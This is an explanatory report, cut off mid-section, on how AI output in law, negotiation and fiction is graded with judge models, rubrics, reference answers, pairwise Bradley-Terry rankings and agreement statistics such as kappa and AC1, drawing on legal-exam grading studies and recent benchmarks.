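# Evaluating AI on legal, negotiation and creative work with judge models and other weak proxies

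## Why do legal, negotiation and creative tasks lack strong benchmarks?

A benchmark for an AI system is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. For arithmetic or computer code, a program can do the scoring by comparing the answer with the correct one or running the code against tests. That doesn't work for writing a legal memo, negotiating a contract or writing a short story. These are *open-ended tasks*, which have too many acceptable outputs for an answer key to list. Evaluators therefore use substitutes, such as having another language model grade the work, asking people which of two drafts is better, measuring how a negotiation came out, or reading many outputs and describing what recurs. How much trust a substitute deserves depends on what it stands in for and why nothing better exists.

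### What an answer key would contain

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (2026), a dataset of 30 legal tasks from Stanford University, Snorkel AI and the legal software company Harvey, includes the familiar corporate-law task of writing to a client about the interim operating covenants in its deal. These covenants restrict what a company may do between signing a transaction and closing it. Part of an answer key is easy to draft, because the agreement contains a definite set of covenants and an email that omits one, such as a ban on new borrowing, is worse for it. But the client also wants to know which restrictions will constrain its business and how careful to be where the wording is vague. That part is harder to put in a key, because two good lawyers would give different advice and both could be right.

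Suppose an AI agent negotiates a job offer for a candidate who would accept $80,000, with an employer who would pay up to $100,000. They settle at $85,000. The contract records the exact salary, and an answer key with both limits would show that the candidate got a quarter of the $20,000 range. But outside a simulation, hardly anyone sees both limits. Even those limits wouldn't show whether the agent misled the employer or harmed the future working relationship.

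An answer key for a 1,500-word story about two sisters clearing out their mother's house would include the word count and the two sisters, but not the qualities that make a reader finish the story.

### From proof checkers to short stories

In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) place evaluations of AI agents on a spectrum of verifiability. Mathematics and code are at one end because they have a *verifier*, a procedure such as a unit test or proof checker that mechanically checks whether an output is correct. Developers use verifiers both to test models and to train them by automatically rewarding each output that passes. Open-ended writing is at the other end because it has no reference solution, so evaluators must rely on human or model judges.

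Negotiation falls between the two, and Zhang and colleagues call it "semi-verifiable". An evaluator can check whether the parties agreed and at what price, but can't verify the quality of their reasoning and language in the same way. Even the outcome needs interpretation. In a salary negotiation, the right result is no deal if the employer's maximum is below the candidate's minimum. When there is a deal, a high salary may be due more to a soft opponent than to the candidate's skill. An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by simulating an opponent whose hidden limits are known, but somebody has to build that verifier, and its design determines which failures it can detect.

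Legal work falls at several points on this spectrum. A grader can check whether a cited case exists or a filing deadline is right, but advice on how hard to press a weak claim is closer to the short story. So most legal tasks contain some checkable parts, and a benchmark designer will be tempted to score only those.

How easily a task's results can be verified also affects what anyone can know about AI progress on it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. It concerns the measurement of AI research, and its evidence is a first round of trials in which expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents had produced, so it offers little support for claims about memos or fiction. Systems could be improving faster where developers can train them against a verifier,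 or they could be improving at open-ended work in ways that the available instruments miss. The reviewers' verdict favours the first explanation for research papers. For legal, negotiation and creative work, nobody can tell which explanation is right without trustworthy measurements.

### The terms of the field

A *proxy* is something an evaluator measures in place of the quality they care about, as a law school uses an exam grade in place of the ability to practise law. The dominant proxy is now the grade given by a *judge model*, a language model prompted or trained to evaluate another system's output. Researchers also call a judge model an "autograder" or "LLM-as-a-judge".

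A human or model judge may be given a *reference answer*, which is an expert's solution to read alongside the work, or a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria with points. A rubric for the email about covenants might give two points for mentioning the ban on new borrowing and one for explaining how to get the other side's consent, and deduct a point for an invented clause. This rubric is instance-specific, meaning it fits only that task. A generic rubric, which might give points for accuracy, clarity and structure, can be used for many tasks. In *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two outputs and picks the better one, and many such choices combine into a ranking.

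*Reliability* is how little a score changes with the grader, the run or the occasion. *Construct validity* is whether the score reflects the quality its users take it to measure. A program that graded legal memos by word count would be perfectly reliable, because it would give the same memo the same mark every time, but it would have little construct validity, because word count is a poor measure of legal quality.

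### Several right answers, and experts who disagree

Argument is central to legal work, and law exam graders reward students for doing it well. In *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, Linn, Klein and Hart (1970) studied essays by 79 American students who had answered the same contracts question. They found that high grades went with writing about major issues rather than minor ones and with arguing both sides. A key that lists only conclusions misses most of this. German graders usually work from a model solution, but Goethe University Frankfurt, in its guide for law exam graders (*Korrekturleitfaden*), advises against following it rigidly, because model solutions often contain only one possible path and any well-reasoned answer can in principle earn a good grade.

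In Germany this is a legal duty as well as good practice. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, describes the rule, which comes from the constitutional court. Graders must not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons. They may still give fewer points to a defensible answer with a weak argument. They also must not count an error twice by penalising later steps that are wrong only because an earlier one was.

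Nagl gives an example of how this defeats a simple answer key. Suppose question A is worth four points and question B is worth six, but B arises only if the answer to A is "yes". A candidate who gives a defensible "no" never reaches B. If the grader marks the script out of ten, the candidate loses six points despite giving a legally defensible answer. If the grader marks it out of four, the candidate can earn full marks for much less work. The model solution does not settle what counts as comparable performance, so an examiner has to decide.

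Examiners disagree a good deal. In the classic American study, *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (1968), Klein and Hart put the same one-hour question into contracts exams at 16 law schools, collected five answers from each, and had professors grade all 80 on a five-point scale. Nagl reports that 17 professors took part, without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grade was .58, on an intraclass correlation that runs from 0 to 1. This means that roughly 58% of the variation in grades came from differences between the answers, and the rest from differences between graders and chance. The average of the whole panel's grades had a reliability of .96.

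Both numbers describe the same grades. If *r* is the reliability of one grader, the standard formula for the reliability of an average over *k* graders is

*k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

With *r* = .58 and *k* = 17, this comes to .96. With three professors it is about .81, and it takes seven to exceed .9. A benchmark could therefore have a dependable human grade for every answer, but it would need about seven experts to read each one.

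Klein and Hart took .58 as a sign that the professors agreed highly. That may be enough for a study that compares groups of students, but it is rather low when a student's grade depends on one reader or a benchmark relies on one expert per answer.

Averaging also removes only the quirks that graders do not share. The professors' average grade correlated .56 with the length of the answer and .25 with the quality of the handwriting. Two laymen also graded the essays, and their average grade correlated .63 with the professors' average. Part of the correlation with length is legitimate, since a longer answer has room for more issues. Still, a panel reliability of .96 is compatible with a shared bias toward long, tidy answers, and adding more professors would not reveal it.

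The German evidence is more recent and looks worse. Hufeld (2024), in *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("a different grade with every marking"), took 15 student scripts from a mock exam in administrative law at the University of Munich and sent them to 23 volunteer graders. Each graded ten scripts, so every script received 15 or 16 grades. The graders had the facts of the case and a model solution, but no scheme for distributing points. On the German scale of 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average. One script's grades ranged from 4 to 14. Another script got a 2, a clear fail, from one grader and an 11 from another.

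A range over 15 graders is naturally wider than the gap between any two of them, so the standard deviation, 1.85 points on average, is the fairer figure. Hufeld compares it with the Bavarian state exam, where two grades that differ by two points are averaged, but a difference of three or more brings in a third examiner. He infers that an error of one point either way is officially tolerable. With a spread of 1.85 points, only about 42% of grades would fall that close to a script's average. The graders also disagreed about which scripts reached the pass mark of 4 points. Four scripts had a failing average, yet 27 of the 61 grades they received were passes.

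This was a beginners' exam, the graders worked unpaid, and Hufeld deliberately did not require experience, because first-time graders also mark real exams. His reliability figures for the three groups of graders run from .50 to .86, with wide margins of error. That range includes both the .58 from 1968 and the .63 that Nagl reports from BenGER, a German benchmark of case solutions, where three reviewers graded the same answers blind. Estimates of a single legal grader's reliability are thus broadly similar across three separate exercises spanning more than half a century.

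The disagreement between graders seems to be partly a defect of the graders rather than a property of the work. Nagl cites a German mock exam in public law in which the spread between graders was 5.25 points without a point scheme and still 2.94 in a group that had one. A scheme can also produce agreement by telling graders what to ignore. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), many judges graded the same student papers, and more than half the variability in the grades came from random error or individual readers' preferences. Using more graders can reduce the random error, but a reader's preference may be a legitimate view of what good writing is. In fiction, where readers' preferences vary even more, an average of their views may match nobody's taste.

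### Clients, outcomes and closed files

Quality in these domains also depends on whom the work is for. One task in *JUDGMENTBENCH* is to revise an indemnification clause (a promise to cover the other side's losses) in the client's favour. A change that helps one party hurts the other, so the same text would need opposite marks depending on which party had hired the lawyer. A general counsel and a first-time founder need different emails about the same covenants. A job candidate who cares most about working from home has negotiated badly if they get an extra $5,000 but have to commute every day. The task description can include the client's wishes, but real clients leave many of theirs unstated, and finding them out is part of the work.

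Real-world results are a weak benchmark for this work because they often come late and depend on more than its quality. Nobody learns whether an indemnification clause was well drafted until someone makes a claim under it, which may never happen. *JUDGMENTBENCH* discusses briefs for summary judgment, the stage at which an American court can decide a case without a trial. A strong brief may lose because the facts are bad or the judge is unsympathetic, and a weak one may win because the law plainly favours its side. Suppose an evaluator showed graders two opposing briefs and tested whether they could pick the winner's. Graders might do well only because they spotted the stronger case, or do poorly despite judging the writing accurately, so the test would not validate their grades. Sales are a similarly poor measure of a story's quality, since they also depend on publicity.

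Realistic test material is also hard to obtain. Lawyers owe their clients confidentiality, which keeps most real files out of public test sets, and companies that sell legal AI have built many of the most realistic benchmarks for their own use. *JUDGMENTBENCH* lists benchmarks by Harvey, Thomson Reuters, Vals AI and Scale AI, of which outsiders can see samples at most. Its own 30 tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a private set of 100 that Harvey compiled in 2024. Former lawyers at large firms wrote those tasks as hypothetical but representative assignments, and the documents attached to the released ones are public. This makes publication possible but sacrifices some realism, because a hypothetical file lacks the history between lawyer and client that shapes real advice.

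Expert time is also scarce. Practising attorneys spent roughly 242 hours grading outputs for *JUDGMENTBENCH*, covering three versions of each of 30 tasks. At an assumed billing rate of $1,000 an hour, that time was worth about $242,000. Few academic groups could repeat this for every new model.

### Why multiple choice and word overlap fall short

Most legal benchmarks avoided all of these problems by asking questions with fixed answers. Multiple-choice and classification tasks are easy to mark and give graders nothing to disagree about, but their construct validity is a problem. Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, gave law students exams with and without the help of GPT-4, then the strongest model available. According to Nagl, students with help gained 29 percentile points on the multiple-choice questions and nothing on the essays. An evaluator who saw only the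 multiple-choice results would have concluded that GPT-4 was a great help in legal analysis.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the experiment doesn't show what current systems can do for a student. It didn't show what GPT-4 could do alone either, since with the best prompts its own exam answers beat those of the average student. The finding about formats still holds. The same students, using the same assistant on the same kind of subject matter, got quite different results from AI help depending on the format.

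The American bar exam is a similar case. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, which Nagl cites, Martínez (2025) estimates that GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile overall and about the 42nd on the essays. Martínez adds that the exam's tasks, especially the multiple-choice questions, do not reflect what practising lawyers do. This mismatch matters somewhat less for human candidates, because a person who knows enough law to pass has usually picked up other skills too. There is less reason to expect those skills in a language model.

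Closed formats have also stopped separating the best systems. LegalBench is a large collection of legal reasoning tasks that a program scores against fixed labels or short reference answers. On Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard of 1 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. The twentieth-place model scored 85.30%. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025 scored 84.32%, so a year and a half of development had added only about four points to the top score. Newer models do not reliably beat their predecessors, and Grok 4.7 scored nearly two points below Grok 4.6. The remaining errors may come from hard questions or from questions whose official answers are open to dispute, and the leaderboard does not show which. Its scores also tell a law firm almost nothing about which of the top three models writes the best memo.

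The older way to evaluate free-form text was to compare it automatically with a reference answer. ROUGE, the best-known metric, counts the words and phrases the two texts share. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so it can give credit for synonyms. Neither closely tracks expert opinion of legal writing. Nagl reports that experts' scores for legal summaries correlated with ROUGE at between .13 and .21 and with BERTScore at .07, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

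Metrics that measure word overlap with a reference text, such as ROUGE, give low marks to a defensible alternative that is worded differently and high marks to a text that copies the reference with one fatal change. "The company may borrow before closing" and "The company may not borrow before closing" differ by one word and give opposite advice, while a correct email that says "any new loan needs the buyer's consent until the deal completes" shares few words with either. In one case from Nagl's survey, among models that wrote analyses of case law, the one with the highest ROUGE score also had the highest rate of unsupported citations. In a study of press releases from German courts, experts gave very different ranks to systems with nearly identical ROUGE scores.

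Nagl finds that since 2025 the leading legal benchmarks have moved from fixed answers and word overlap to task-specific rubrics. Experts write or start each rubric, and a judge model applies it.

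## How does a judge model turn a text into a score?

A judge model writes text, like any other language model, so turning its reply into a benchmark score takes several more steps. This section illustrates them with a small piece of legal work. A customer sends a software supplier a draft contract with the clause "Supplier shall indemnify Customer against all losses arising from this Agreement". The supplier's lawyer asks an AI system to revise the clause in the supplier's favour, and the system returns "Supplier shall indemnify Customer against losses caused by Supplier's negligence, up to the Annual Fees". This is much safer for the supplier, but the contract doesn't define "Annual Fees", so the parties could later fight over the size of the cap.

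*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which presents a small open model for Japanese law, includes a test much like this one. A model gets a scenario and one clause from the other side, and has to list the risks for its client and the points to negotiate, then write a revised clause. Claude Opus 5.5 grades the answer against three to six checklist points from the official commentary on the contract. Open models covered 17% to 27% of the points and Opus covered 47.5%, but an Opus model graded Opus's answers.

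### From prompt to number

The evaluator's program first assembles a prompt. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a general scheme in which the prompt consists of an instruction and the content to grade. The instruction holds the original task, the kind of verdict wanted and any rubric or reference answer. The content is one text, a pair of texts or a longer list. For the supplier's clause, the program would paste in the lawyer's request, the customer's wording and the revision. A judge given only these can't detect that "Annual Fees" is undefined, because the definitions are elsewhere in the contract. Adding the whole contract solves that problem but makes every call longer and more expensive.

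Evaluators usually ask for a short explanation before the verdict, because a language model writes from left to right and reasoning that came after the verdict could not affect it. A program then has to find the verdict in the reply. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) required the judge to put its rating in double square brackets, which a program can search for. Many newer judges reply in JSON, a data format with named fields. In one of that paper's tests, the weaker judges of 2023 broke the required format in up to 3.8% of cases. When a reply breaks the format, the evaluator must ask again, drop the case or count it as a failure. Once the program has found the verdict, it normally uses only that and not the explanation.

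If judges use different scales, the program also converts their scores. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, a score of 70 out of 100 becomes 1 + 6 × 0.70 = 5.2. But the choice of scale can also change the judge's verdict. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences on four scales, with three levels of detail in the prompt. After conversion to the 1-to-7 scale, the judges' average scores differed from the human ones by only 0.11 points, but changing the scale alone could shift a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. Judges using a scale from −3 to 3 overrated toxicity, probably because they read zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint of the scale. Rating a sentence is much simpler than grading a clause, so these figures may understate how much the design matters for legal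 work.

### A single overall score

The simplest design is to ask the judge for one number. Zheng and colleagues prompted the judge to consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, and to rate the answer from 1 to 10. This is the cheapest design because it takes one call per text and nobody has to write anything for the particular task. But a score of 7 for the revised clause doesn't show whether it lost points for the undefined term or for a clumsy sentence. The judge also determines how much each fault counts, and a new version of the judge may weight them differently.

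Using a rubric can greatly change the score an answer gets. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal practice, gives an example about lottery winnings after a couple had divorced on paper but gone on living together. One answer got 76.5 points out of 80 from a judge without a rubric, but only 49 when a rubric was used. With the rubric, it kept full marks for its conclusion but got only 10 of 20 points for the facts and 5 of 20 for the statutes it cited. The researchers picked this case to illustrate the benefit of rubrics, so it doesn't show how often such gaps occur. The lower score is also the better one only if the missing facts and statutes deserved that many points.

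### Rubrics and their arithmetic

The generic rubric in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) has nine dimensions, including risk allocation and formal drafting quality, and covers 22 types of contract clause. Experts need to write such a rubric only once, and it allows comparisons between tasks. For the supplier's clause, though, the judge still has to work out what a good allocation of risk would be, so it keeps much of the discretion it has when giving a single overall score. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a compromise from health care, in which a system sorts expert-written criteria into a reusable library and selects the relevant ones for each query.

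An instance-specific rubric removes more of the judge's discretion. For the supplier's clause, a lawyer might write these yes-or-no items:

| Item | Points | Judge's answer | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits the indemnity to losses from the supplier's own fault | +8 | Yes | 8 |
| Caps the total amount | +6 | Yes | 6 |
| Excludes lost profits and other indirect losses | +4 | No | 0 |
| Requires the customer to report claims promptly | +2 | No | 0 |
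| Uses a term that the contract does not define | −5 | Yes | −5 |

The clause earns 8 + 6 − 5 = 9 points. The most it could have earned is 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 20, so its score is 9/20, or 45%. Without the penalty, its score would have been 70%. Two large legal benchmarks use this formula, with points from −10 to 10. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) covers law and finance, and *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers Chinese law.

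This formula can produce negative scores. A revision that missed all four good points and used an undefined term would get −5/20, or −25%. Akyürek and colleagues leave such scores as they are for single tasks but raise a negative benchmark average to zero. To compare categories of criteria, they use a second formula that subtracts the lowest possible score from both the points earned and the maximum. The clause then gets (9 + 5)/(20 + 5) = 56%. It would get the same score under the first formula if the lawyer had phrased the last item positively, as "uses only defined terms", worth +5. The choice of formula matters most for weak answers. A system that returned the customer's clause unchanged would get 0% under the first formula and 20% under the second, which gives it credit for avoiding undefined terms even though it wrote nothing new.

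Negative items can also confuse a judge, because a "yes" counts against the text. Chen, Li and colleagues therefore instruct their judge, Qwen3.6-27B, to decide only whether the text fits the item's description, and show it examples of negative items. The judge checks one item at a time and returns an explanation and "true" or "false", but doesn't calculate the total. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) explicitly separates judging from scoring in the same way. The judge returns a pass or fail for each criterion, and a program adds up the results using fixed weights. Anyone who disagrees with the weights can change them and recompute the scores without running the judge again.

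In both legal benchmarks, each item must test only one thing and must not overlap with another. If the lawyer added "the size of the cap is unclear" at −4, the supplier's clause would lose nine points instead of five for the same undefined term. German examiners must also avoid this kind of double counting.

Yes-or-no items don't record differences of degree, so a badly worded cap earns the same six points as a perfect one. They also leave out whatever the lawyer didn't foresee. A revision that protected the supplier by making the customer buy insurance might be excellent, but this rubric would give it no points for the idea.

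Instance-specific rubrics are expensive to write. Chen, Li and colleagues paid three experts per question $44 to $74 each for a reference answer and a rubric. The 872 questions cost about $154,000, and 649 of them passed quality control. Their rubrics have 12,337 items, so grading the study's 18 models took about 222,000 verdicts. With that many verdicts, the price of the judge matters. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it agreed with experts about as well as GPT-4.1 did and cost less to run.

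The last step is to combine the task scores. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, converts each task's score to a percentage and takes the plain average. If the same system got 9 of 20 points for the clause and 60 of 100 for a long memo, it would score (45% + 60%)/2 = 52.5%. Pooling the points would give 69/120 = 57.5%, because the memo would count five times as much as the clause. The plain average prevents tasks with long rubrics from dominating, but it gives a one-sentence clause the same weight as a memo. With either method, a reader can't tell from the final figure whether a system is mediocre at everything or excellent at memos and dangerous with clauses.

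### Grading against a reference answer

A reference answer for the supplier's clause would be the version an expert would have sent. *BenGER* (2026) combines reference solutions with a generic rubric that follows the steps of a German legal opinion. Its main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, gets the task, then the reference solution, then the solution to grade.

A reference helps most when the judge might otherwise accept a plausible mistake. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing it each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, even though it could solve some of the problems when asked separately. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and gave it that solution as the reference, it failed in 3 of 20. A reference doesn't have to come from an expert, but a judge that gets the law wrong will also write a wrong reference.

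Writing one reference answer takes less expert time than writing a full rubric, but like a German model solution, the answer shows only one way of doing the job. The evaluator can tell the judge to accept alternatives, but then has to rely on the judge to recognise them. Chen, Li and colleagues have experts use the reference answer to write a rubric, and the judge grades against that rubric instead of matching responses directly to the reference.

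Even when judges are given the correct answer, they differ in the kinds of mistakes they make. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave ten judge models difficult questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and the verified solutions. The judges classified 96.5% of the answers correctly, but their leniency, the share of a judge's errors that come from accepting wrong answers, differed by up to 56 percentage points. Two judges with the same accuracy could therefore give a system different scores.

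### Pairwise comparison and the Bradley-Terry model

In a pairwise comparison, the judge gets the supplier's clause and another system's revision, so nobody has to define a scoring scale. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to frame the choice. The judge may have to pick a winner, may also be allowed to declare a tie, or may also say whether the tied texts are both good or both bad.

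Judges can favour a text because of its position, so evaluators usually run each comparison in both orders. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same text won both times, and otherwise recorded a tie. Chen, Dong and colleagues averaged the two results. Running both orders doubles the number of calls. With many comparisons, an evaluator can avoid the extra calls by assigning positions at random, which balances the bias across the whole set but leaves it in each verdict.

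The verdicts then have to become a ranking. Zheng and colleagues used each model's average win rate, which is easy to read but flatters a model that met weak opponents. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this. It gives every system *i* a strength θᵢ and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

A program finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely. If two systems are equally strong, the gap between their strengths is zero and each wins half the time. If system A's clauses beat system B's 70% of the time, the gap is ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. Only the gaps are meaningful, because adding 10 to every strength wouldn't change any prediction.

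The strengths also predict the results of comparisons that nobody has run. If B also beats a third system, C, 70% of the time, the gap between A and C is about 1.69, and A should beat C about 84% of the time. An evaluator using the Bradley-Terry model can therefore run only some of the pairs, provided that the comparisons link all the systems together. Eighteen systems form 153 pairs, so comparing all of them on 30 tasks in both orders takes 9,180 calls, against 540 for giving each text a single score. However, the model assumes that one number can describe each system. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, perhaps because they are good at different things, no set of strengths can reproduce the results.

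Pairwise comparison also doesn't measure absolute quality, so the supplier's clause could win every comparison and still be unfit to send. A narrow win counts as much as a large one, and the ranking doesn't show why one text beat another.

### Panels, repeated runs and trained judges

Evaluators can add several safeguards to any of these designs. The simplest is blinding, which means leaving out the name of the system that wrote the text, though a recognisable style can still reveal which system it was.

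A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so running the judge repeatedly shows how much of a score is chance. The *BenGER* team ran its judge three times on one part of the benchmark. Many evaluators also set the judge's "temperature", which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero. Grading one clause three times measures only the judge's consistency, so an evaluator who wants to know how consistently the system drafts must have it write three clauses.

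Using several different judge models reduces the effect of any one model's quirks. In *Magis-Bench*, Pires, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had four judge models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic grade 23 systems on questions from exams for future Brazilian judges. Each model graded blind, using the official rubric at temperature zero, and the researchers averaged the four scores. The judge models ranked the systems almost identically, and leaving out any one of them moved no system by more than two places. But some graded more harshly than others. The best system got 6.45 out of 10 from GPT-5.1 and 7.43 from Gemini 3 Pro, which was the most generous judge for 19 of the 23 systems. Scores from different judge models are therefore hard to compare even when their rankings match.

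This panel made four times as many calls as a single judge would have, but a panel need not cost more. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which a panel of smaller, more varied models agreed with human judgement more closely than one large judge did, and cost much less. However, averaging the scores hides disagreement, and the clauses on which judges disagree may be the ones a lawyer should read. Averaging also doesn't remove any bias that all the graders share, as with Klein and Hart's professors.

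Another option is to train a model specifically for grading. Zheng and colleagues trained a small open model, Vicuna-13B, on people's votes and called the first results promising. A trained judge can be cheap to run, and its owner can keep the same version for years, whereas a company may withdraw a commercial model. But it may learn to grade only the kind of text it has seen. In the title of a 2024 study cited in *TrustJudge* (2025), Huang and colleagues concluded that a fine-tuned judge "is not a general substitute for GPT-4", though the models they compared are now old.

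### Where the method came from and how common it is

Researchers had already tried using language models as graders before Zheng and colleagues did the first systematic study in 2023. They built two collections of human preferences. For the first, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from writing to maths. The second came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month.

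On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of the votes in which neither side declared a tie, while people agreed with each other on 81%. This finding made the method standard because it suggested that a judge model could replace a human grader at a fraction of the cost. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. Agreement ranged from about 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The people were judging answers to general questions, so these results provide little evidence of how a judge model would compare with a lawyer reading an indemnity clause.

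The method still spread quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to analyse 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences. Fewer than 1% used judge models before 2023, but 46% did in 2025, when judge models overtook human evaluation (43%). By 2026, all the new legal benchmarks described here, from China, Germany, Brazil and Japan, used judge models to grade answers. Judge models are about as common in industry. *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, found that 53.3% of organisations that evaluate their AI agents use judge models and 59.8% use human review. Checks on judge models have not kept pace, and only 16% of the 2025 papers that Yang and colleagues analysed compared a judge model's verdicts with those of people.

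## What would show that a judge's score measures quality?

Researchers who check a judge model usually measure how often it agrees with human graders. Agreement is easy to measure but not decisive, because a judge can agree with people by luck or by making the same mistakes they do.

### Agreement by luck

Suppose a lawyer and a judge model each mark the same 100 memos as pass or fail. Each passes 90, and they agree on 84. Two graders who passed 90% of the memos at random would both pass about 81 (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail about one (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82 without reading anything. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts this chance agreement and divides by the most that the graders could have added to it:

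κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The low value here reflects a real problem, because the judge failed only two of the ten memos that the lawyer failed, and a random choice of ten would have included one on average. For a firm that wants the judge to stop bad memos, a kappa of .11 describes the judge much better than 84% agreement.

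Kappa also depends on how common each mark is. If each grader had passed half the memos and they had still agreed on 84, expected chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be .68. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox, and some prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less affected when one mark is much more common than the other. For the two graders who each passed 90 memos, AC1 is .80.

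Xu, Lindholm and colleagues (2026), in *LP-Eval*, chose AC1 for this reason. They had two language models write 100 legal propositions (short statements of what the law is) from decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union. Two legally trained annotators graded them on a scale from 1 to 3 and gave mostly high marks. Of the three open models that acted as judges, OLMo 3 and Saul gave every proposition the top mark. The third, GPT-OSS, which had also written half of the propositions, reached an AC1 of .91 with one annotator and .93 with the other, close to the .94 between the annotators themselves. But the annotators rated propositions from well-established cases higher than those from recent ones (2.66 against 2.35 on average), while GPT-OSS's marks showed no significant difference between the two groups.

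AC1 can be high even when a judge makes no distinctions. In the memo example, a judge that passed all 100 would agree with the lawyer on 90. Its AC1 would be .89, higher than that of the judge that failed some memos, while its kappa would be zero. When marks are this lopsided, an evaluator needs to see how the judge marked the few weak texts.

### Choosing an agreement statistic

Most legal grades have more than two levels, so evaluators also use other statistics. *Weighted kappa* measures agreement beyond chance between two graders on an ordered scale, with partial credit for near misses. The *intraclass correlation*, the measure behind the law professors' .58, shows how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the texts. *Krippendorff's alpha* measures agreement beyond chance among any number of graders, even if some graders skipped texts. *Rank correlation* measures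 only how similarly two graders order the texts.

Suppose an examiner gives four German exam scripts 2, 5, 8 and 11 points, and a judge model gives them 5, 8, 11 and 14. The ordinary and rank correlations are both 1, but every grade is three points too high, and the script that failed with 2 points now passes. The intraclass correlation is .77 in the version that counts leniency as an error and 1 in the version that ignores it, so a study has to state which version it used. If the offset is the same for all systems, it doesn't change their ranking, but it matters a great deal when the score decides whether a memo is fit to send.

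### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgements. The newest models dated from March 2026 and are now several releases old. The judges compared pairs of answers from MT-Bench, JudgeBench (350 pairs labelled for objective correctness) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer). The researchers measured agreement with the labels on all three benchmarks, repeated judgements three to five times for most judges, and swapped the order of the answers. To keep the judges comparable, they switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the judges might do better in normal use.

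On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 percentage points above its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best by kappa, had 85% raw agreement and a kappa of .51. Chance can't explain all of this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance. With three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie) and chance agreement of about a third, 85% would give a kappa of about .78. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie. On RewardBench, where one answer always wins, the gap averaged only 10 points. If ties do explain much of the gap, these judges are weak at recognising that two answers are equally good, which legal graders often need to do.

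A judge's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. This is partly because all the kappas on MT-Bench fell between .38 and .51, so tiny differences decided the order, while on JudgeBench they ranged from .27 to .88. Gemini 3.1 Pro was first or second on all three benchmarks. The benchmarks test different things, and none of them measures how well a judge grades legal advice.

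The study found almost no preference for longer answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below .011 for all 21 judges, though the researchers tried only one prompt. But the labels themselves can be partly predicted from surface features of the answers, such as length. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors that used only such features. These reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public collections, including 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge could therefore agree with people fairly often without assessing quality.

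Norman and colleagues also found that a judge can be very consistent and badly biased. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts every time, with a test-retest reliability of .992. But when it judged each pair in both orders, one position won about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a judge with no position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of .988, and one position won about 62% of the time. Repeated runs can therefore help detect an erratic judge, but they aren't enough to show that a judge's scores measure quality.

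### Exam statistics applied to judges

Some researchers borrow other reliability statistics from classical test theory, the mathematics behind school and psychological tests. One is the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, which is attractive because it needs no human grades. It measures how strongly texts that meet one checklist item tend to meet the others.

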